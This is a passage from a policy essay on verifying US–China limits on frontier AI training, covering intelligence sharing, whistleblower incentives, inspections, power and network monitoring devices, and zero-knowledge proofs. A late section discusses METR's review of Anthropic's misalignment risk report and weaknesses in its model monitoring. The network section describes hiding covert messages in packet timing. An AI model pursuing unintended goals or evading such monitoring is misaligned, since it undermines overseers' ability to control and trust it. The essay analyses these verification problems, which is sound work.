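Scher and colleagues give national intelligence a large role. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would jointly locate existing chips using supply-chain records, spying, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a suspected site). A technical body would coordinate verification. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The draft gives special consideration to those two countries' own efforts to check compliance.

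This arrangement is politically realistic, because neither power is likely to stake its security on the word of an outside body, and the draft lets each check the other to its own satisfaction. Its obvious weakness as a place to deposit secrets is that the governments in charge would be the two most likely suspects. An American officer with an informant in a Chinese data centre would want to know which of the technical body's staff could open the file and whom they answered to. A Chinese officer with an informant in Texas would have the same questions. The draft acknowledges that verification risks leaking sensitive information. Protecting a human source would depend on rules that kept the Council's own members away from the raw submissions.

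Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 mechanisms for checking whether anyone is doing forbidden research, eight of them aimed at covert projects. They include intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers, sting operations and international search warrants. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve the warrants to prevent both lax self-policing and foreign overreach. Such a judge could be useful in the engineer's case, because country A would need to persuade one vetted person, rather than a whole board, that a search was justified.

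Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as one precedent. It lets a party demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, which that state cannot refuse. No party has ever used this power. It may have deterred some violations, but its disuse suggests that a legal right to inspect does not make governments willing to accuse each other. Scher also suggests that a government might oversee interviews with its own researchers to guard against misconduct, but few researchers would expose a state project in front of one of that state's officials.

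Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on monitoring known facilities than on finding hidden ones. By their count, six include challenge inspections, five include protections for whistleblowers and four include human intelligence or interviews. Their comparison leaves out institutional design, so it does not cover how a body would protect the intelligence it received. Carnegie and Carson's theory suggests that such protection could determine whether agencies submit any intelligence.

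### Whistleblowers

The engineer in the example could also go directly to the inspectorate. Carnegie and Carson's theory is mainly about states, which keep quiet about their own violations and those of their friends. An employee may have no such loyalty, so whistleblowers could provide evidence that no government would submit, including evidence against the informed states. The 1,386 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* show that many insiders worry about the speed of AI development, though signing a public statement is much safer than reporting a secret state project.

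An individual faces a dilemma similar to a state's, but personally risks prison or worse. Scher proposes anonymous channels, financial rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The model for the rewards is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI inspectorate without the power to impose fines would need another source of money. Reporting would probably also be uneven, because employees run less risk in countries with independent courts and a free press. An inspectorate could receive more reports about American companies than about Chinese ones, even if both were equally compliant.

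Automation may reduce the number of potential informants. Scher estimates that between thousands and tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development, and expects AI systems to do much more of the research within several years. A secret project that once needed 500 researchers might then need only 20, and its managers could choose all of them for their loyalty. Nuclear inspectors have not faced this problem to the same degree, since an enrichment plant needs builders, suppliers and operators. A large data centre also needs builders and suppliers, but they need not know what model it is training.

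### When the suspects hold the evidence

The IAEA's largest supplier of intelligence usually reported on much weaker states. In AI, the United States and China are the countries most able to run a secret project and best equipped to discover each other's. Selective disclosure could be less lopsided than in the nuclear case, because each would have a motive to report the other to the inspectorate. Smaller states would still depend on what the two chose to submit, and neither would have much reason to report an ally.

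The inspectorate's reputation for neutral expertise would be harder to build. Few people can tell a large training run from permitted work, and many of them have worked for the companies under suspicion. China would have little reason to accept a finding against it from former employees of OpenAI and Google, and the United States would have little reason to accept one from former employees of DeepSeek. The inspectorate could train its own staff or recruit from countries with no frontier developer, but it would need to do so before the first serious accusation.

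A bilateral agreement removes much of the reason to use an inspectorate. Incriminating evidence is valuable partly because it persuades undecided governments, and a two-party deal has no undecided governments to persuade. A already believes its engineer, and B knows what it is doing. If the benefit of exposure fell from 10 to 3 in the earlier example, submitting the tip would yield 2.4 − 3 = −0.6, and A would keep it to itself. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START instead authorised each side to watch the other with its own satellites and sensors, and forbade interference with them. A bilateral AI agreement could do the same for large data centres, but those methods are weakest against the hidden sites at issue here.

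With more parties to the agreement, an accuser again has other governments to persuade. Several of the governments that control the chip supply chain, however, have close security ties to the United States. They might act on a confirmed finding against China, but would find it much harder to cut off American companies after a confirmed finding against the United States. China would therefore gain less than the United States from submitting evidence, however well the inspectorate protected it.

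Publishing a violation could also speed up the race that the agreement was meant to slow, which is the threat mechanism from Carnegie and Carson's 2018 article. Scher and colleagues anticipate that leaders who fear a covert project may weigh that danger against abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A has good reason to submit the tip if it expects B to stop once caught, but if it expects B to carry on, it may prefer that no other government finds out. The inspectorate could give B a short period to halt the run and declare it before publishing anything, but the run reaches the threshold 58 days after it starts, so B could use that period to finish.

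But silence about a hidden project is less reassuring in AI than it was for Israel's bomb. Scher and colleagues expect that, if declarations were voluntary, China would assume that the United States was hiding chips, and vice versa. A government that suspicious may race against a project that doesn't exist. If inspectors followed up a mistaken tip and found an ordinary commercial data centre, they could remove one reason to race, although they could not show that there was no other site.

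## Proving one's own compliance without giving away models or methods

The owner of a wrongly suspected data centre could clear itself by opening its records, which might include the training code and data, a log of what every chip did, and the finished model weights. But a competitor that saw the code could train its own models more cheaply, and the logs might show which military or intelligence agencies use the building.

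The owner therefore faces a disclosure dilemma like the one the World Trade Organization's confidentiality rules address for firms' business secrets. Model weights are more dangerous to share than a secret such as a shipyard's costs, which a competitor can learn and still have to build the ships. A competitor that copies the weights can run the model the same day.

In the earlier numerical example, a confidential body kept 80% of the benefit of disclosure and left 20% of the loss. If a company values clearing itself at 10 and would lose 100 from the theft of its weights, submitting evidence to that body yields 8 − 20 = −12, so the company stays silent. A method that kept the same benefit but left only 2% of the loss would yield 8 − 2 = 6, so the company would submit.

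Companies also worry about what others can learn from a model's outputs alone. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competitors. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), a US official says Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

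An inspector's archive of replies from an unreleased model would be well worth stealing if the American official is right, though its theft would do less damage if distillation is only one factor. An archive from a model already on sale would give a thief little, since any customer can collect replies.

Some technical facts may be less sensitive than companies assume. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand industry-level technical figures, so sharing them is unlikely to change the balance between the two countries. This argument does not extend to model weights and training code.

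### When the inspector is the rival

The organisation in Carnegie and Carson's account keeps a secret from the people who could exploit it, but in an agreement between the United States and China, those people may be the ones asking to see the evidence. Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this problem the transparency–security trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. An inspection thorough enough to show that a military base holds no banned weapons may also reveal how to attack the base. They note that this creates a new disclosure dilemma, similar in structure to Carnegie and Carson's.

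In their model, one state may arm in secret while another monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, G the advantage that success would bring, *k* the cost of trying, and τ the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the extra value created by the deal, which a cheat loses when caught. Leaving out the model's discounting of future gains, the state has no reason to cheat if

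[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − *k*.

With the invented values λ = 0.2, G = 7, *k* = 0.2 and S = 2, the right side is 1.2 and the left side is 0.4 + 1.6τ, so monitoring must catch at least half of all attempts.

But closer monitoring also gives the monitoring state more information that it could use in a war or an arms race. Beyond some value of τ, the monitoring state would do better to exploit that information than to keep the deal. If that value is 0.7, any level of monitoring between 0.5 and 0.7 supports an agreement. If it is 0.4, no level does, even though both states would gain from one.

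Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing useful except compliance, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This result may be less encouraging for AI because their model treats arming purely as a cost, while training a frontier model also earns money, which could leave much less to gain from restraint. Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* that a country expecting a durable and decisive lead poses another obstacle, because it would have no incentive to join even an agreement that merely gave its rival warning.

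A promise of secrecy from an international body may not be enough, as Iraq's experience suggests. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing international inspectors. Many of the disputed visits were to Saddam Hussein's palaces or to the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took Iraq's resistance as evidence that it still had weapons.

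AI data centres hold a similar mix of secrets. Daley observes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a closed state more, because inspectors learn more that was not already public. China might therefore demand more protection than the United States for the same inspection, although American companies may have more valuable models to lose.

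A neutral third party could in principle remove the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep everything else it learned secret. Technical methods could reduce how much the third party needs to see. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls the general aim structured transparency, in which the parties agree on a few claims that outsiders can check and withhold everything else.

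*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in November, distinguishes oversight-based, infrastructure-based and proof-based verification. It treats the three as complementary and says that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Inspections are a form of oversight, monitoring devices and shared data centres are infrastructure, and cryptography can supply proofs. The verifier generally learns most about the inspected party's work through oversight, less through infrastructure and least through proofs.

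### Inspectors inside the building

On-site access is the most familiar method. Inspectors count chips, read logs and question staff, then report whether the site's work matches its declaration. They may also learn how the owner connects its chips, where the bottlenecks are and how quickly the country could assemble more computing power for an emergency.

Negotiators can reduce these leaks by restricting what inspectors see. When the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. American policymakers eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories. In the second round, the United States proposed access to only one production facility. It also devised a sensor that would detect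 whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles.

Coe and Vaynman credit these changes, along with a Soviet reassessment of the risks, with making the 1987 treaty possible. Both governments accepted a greater chance of missing some violations to keep more secrets. The legal practice is therefore mature, but AI has no equivalent of the missile sensor, which relied on physical differences between missile types. The same chips can run both permitted and forbidden work.

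### Devices on chips and cables

A monitoring device can stay in the building after the inspectors leave. Some chips already have confidential computing features, which keep data in an encrypted environment and let the chip attest to the software it is running. The verifier receives the attestation instead of the code or weights. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May workshop on AI verification, points out that anyone relying on the attestation must trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever manages its keys. Confidential computing also offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and a government that owns the building has plenty of time to attempt them. Current versions are generally unsuitable for training or running the largest models.

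Power meters and similar sensors sit outside the chips, so their readings do not depend on the owner's hardware or software. The readings are also coarse, so they reveal less about the work being done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that, in the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of a machine's declared capacity. It also found that a schedule designed to evade detection could hide at least 41%, and that additional checks and restrictions could reduce the worst-case bound to 5.9%.

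Another possibility is to monitor the links between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on every link that computes a hash of the data passing through, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data.

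The verifier can later name hashes and require the owner to send the matching data to a separate facility for checking. If the owner has misreported a fraction *p* of all records and the verifier picks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 gives the verifier about a 96% chance of finding one, regardless of the total amount of traffic. If one in 100,000 is false, the verifier would need to check about 320,000 records to have the same chance.

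Each side also needs to know that the other is not using the device to smuggle information. The owner could hide messages in the timing of packets or in unused header fields, so the device changes the timing and overwrites those fields with random values that both sides help generate. An optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the owner can confirm that it contains only hashes.

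Cankaya and colleagues have a design but no finished device, and expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The device would make it harder to get the results of forbidden work out of a data centre undetected, but would not stop the data centre from running that work. Inspectors would still have to make sure that no cable or radio link bypassed the device. The design also leaves open how to stop someone from hiding messages in the text that users send to a model.

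### A data centre guarded by both sides

The records selected by the verifier still have to be opened somewhere. One proposal is a separate data centre that both governments control and monitor. The owner would send in the recorded inputs and outputs, along with any model or code needed to repeat the work. Machines there would rerun the computation and report whether the results matched. Another test would check whether the work was permitted, and the verifier would see only the conclusions of both checks.

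This would resemble a physical version of Carnegie and Carson's vault, with computers doing some of the vetting. It could also protect the verifier's secrets. At the AViD workshop, Koen van der Veen of the non-profit OpenMined discussed audits in which the developer doesn't hand over its model and the auditor doesn't reveal its tests. Governments might use such a system for classified tests of whether a model can help design weapons.

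Repeating a computation exactly is hard because adding the same numbers in a different order on AI chips can slightly change the result, which can change the words a model produces. At the workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that deals with this problem for models answering questions. A jointly guarded facility for checking large training runs would be a much bigger undertaking.

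The facility would also be an attractive target, since a hidden transmitter or compromised chip could expose everything sent there. Cankaya and colleagues avoid jointly trusted processors in their network device, but leave monitoring the checking facility to others. A company could reduce the danger by sending small samples instead of its whole archive, but a test that needed the weights would still put the entire model at risk.

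### Proofs that reveal only the answer

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University advocates such methods in China, and points out in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that an event happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

In November 2026 Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements to pace AI development. The provider publishes a commitment, a small file that binds it to specific model weights without disclosing them. It can then attach a proof to a reply, and anyone with the commitment can check that those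 weights produced the reply. The checker still sees the reply, so the method does not prevent distillation.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes, and that the commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much computing per GPU as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Proving only a random 1% of replies would reduce the added computing to about 72% of what running the model normally takes.

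Identifying the model behind a reply is also a much narrower task than showing how much computation went into training it. Researchers at the workshop discussed extending zero-knowledge proofs to training, which still needs research. Even a perfect proof about one training run would not cover other runs on chips the verifier did not know about. Inspectors would need an inventory of chips, or devices like the network taps, to check that the owner had left nothing out.

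*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, concluded that verifying rules on data-centre AI could be possible within a few years with serious effort. The proof prototype and the network design are signs of progress towards that, but neither can yet verify a frontier training run.

### What three kinds of evidence would reveal

Suppose a company declares under the example agreement a training run of at most 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The run uses 50,000 H100-class chips for 60 days, or 72 million chip-hours. The company could offer the verifier three kinds of evidence.

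| Evidence | What it shows about the declared limit | What else a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer | Whether the run stayed below the limit | Very little from one answer |
| A chip-hour total | The run probably used 0.8 to 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations | The approximate cost of the run and how much computing it tied up |
| A log of the timing and volume of traffic | Little about the total, but possible signs of undeclared work | The pace of experiments, outages and customer demand |

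The estimate from chip-hours assumes that the run used between 30% and 50% of each chip's capacity. The resulting range includes the declared limit, so the total chip-hours can't show whether the run stayed within it, even though disclosing them reveals more than the yes-or-no answer does. However, the yes-or-no answer is useful only if the verifier trusts the method that produced it.

Repeated answers can also reveal more than intended. If a verifier could keep asking whether the total was above some chosen number, seven questions would narrow it to 1/128 of the original range. Weekly answers about whether a run had passed the threshold would show roughly when it did. An agreement would need to limit the number and wording of questions as well as the detail in each answer.

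### Daley's feedback loop

A rival could combine even a narrow compliance report with satellite images, hiring records and scientific publications to infer a company's development schedule. Daley thinks improvements in AI make this worse, because the software that detects forbidden training can also extract secrets from data that looks harmless. A country also has to consider what future systems might extract from the data it hands over today.

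He describes a feedback loop. A country that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stronger verification, which requires more intrusive access and so increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology could therefore leave less room for agreement.

Daley's historical example is the 1963 negotiation over nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. The science limited the plausible answers to how many inspections were enough, but governments had to decide how much doubt to accept.

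Daley's main remedy is filterability, which means that a monitoring system should separate the proof of compliance from other secrets and let the inspected party verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. The splitter in Cankaya and colleagues' design partly does this, since the owner can check every hash sent to the verifier. Daley also wants independent experts to measure how much information a system leaks when verifiers query it repeatedly or combine its results with other data.

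Daley expects filterability to slow the loop but not break it. He calls it conjecture that monitoring of frontier computing could achieve filterability against a hostile state, and notes that recent research on minimal disclosure has covered only six limited tasks. Nor can any safeguard inside the system control what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere.

The missile negotiations give some grounds for more optimism. The United States and the Soviet Union escaped a similar deadlock by accepting narrower inspections and more remaining doubt. But this required both governments to change their views, as well as a better sensor. Governments that expect AI to be decisive may also find an undetected training run harder to tolerate than the two governments found an undetected missile.

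### An outside body that has seen withheld evidence

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already published conclusions based on evidence that an AI company withheld from the public. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend). Anthropic gave the reviewers its internal report, which contained material missing from the public version.

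Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore learned, without seeing the hidden evidence, that it was unfavourable, as Carnegie and Carson's organisation is supposed to allow.

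Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and its feedback led to only minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. The criticism it allowed is some evidence that the reviewers were independent. But a company with a veto could suppress a worse finding, and the public might never know that the review had happened.

A second review in November had better terms. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material mattered to its findings. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

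For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time, in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside those companies. Competing firms will evidently let the same outside body assess them, at least when they choose to take part and have a say over publication.

All four companies are American, and none of these exercises tested compliance with an international limit. China would have much less reason to give such access to an American non-profit. Voluntary reviews also still allow selective disclosure, since a company with damaging records can decline. An agreement between states would need to make participation compulsory and remove the power of veto, while still protecting the secrets that made companies cautious.

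### What the organisation would still have to be trusted with

Technical proof of compliance could greatly reduce the secrets an international organisation holds. If the organisation never receives the model weights, neither a corrupt employee nor a foreign intelligence service can steal them from its files.

Some of the organisation's work would still require trust. Someone has to choose the claims to test, inspect the devices, confirm that they cover every cable and decide whether an unexpected result comes from a violation or a broken sensor. FlashProve also requires such work, on a smaller scale. Its developers used a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical reasoning, to verify the security of its protocol. But they do not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match, so people still have to compare them.

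Technical proof therefore reduces how much the organisation must be trusted with, mostly because it sees fewer secrets. Its competence and neutrality matter more, because the public would see a simple answer and few of the decisions behind it. Daley suggests a panel that both sides trust to examine sensitive tests, protect the methods and publish its conclusions with an estimate of their uncertainty. Such a panel would be a confidential organisation of the kind Carnegie and Carson describe, even if it never handled a model's weights.

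Better proofs would also make a refusal to cooperate harder to excuse. A company that refused a test it had accepted as safe would have a much weaker case for secrecy than South Korea had in the shipbuilding dispute. Secrecy would still be a good excuse if a company believed the test could leak its weights, which is a reason to let both sides try to break the test before anyone relies on it.
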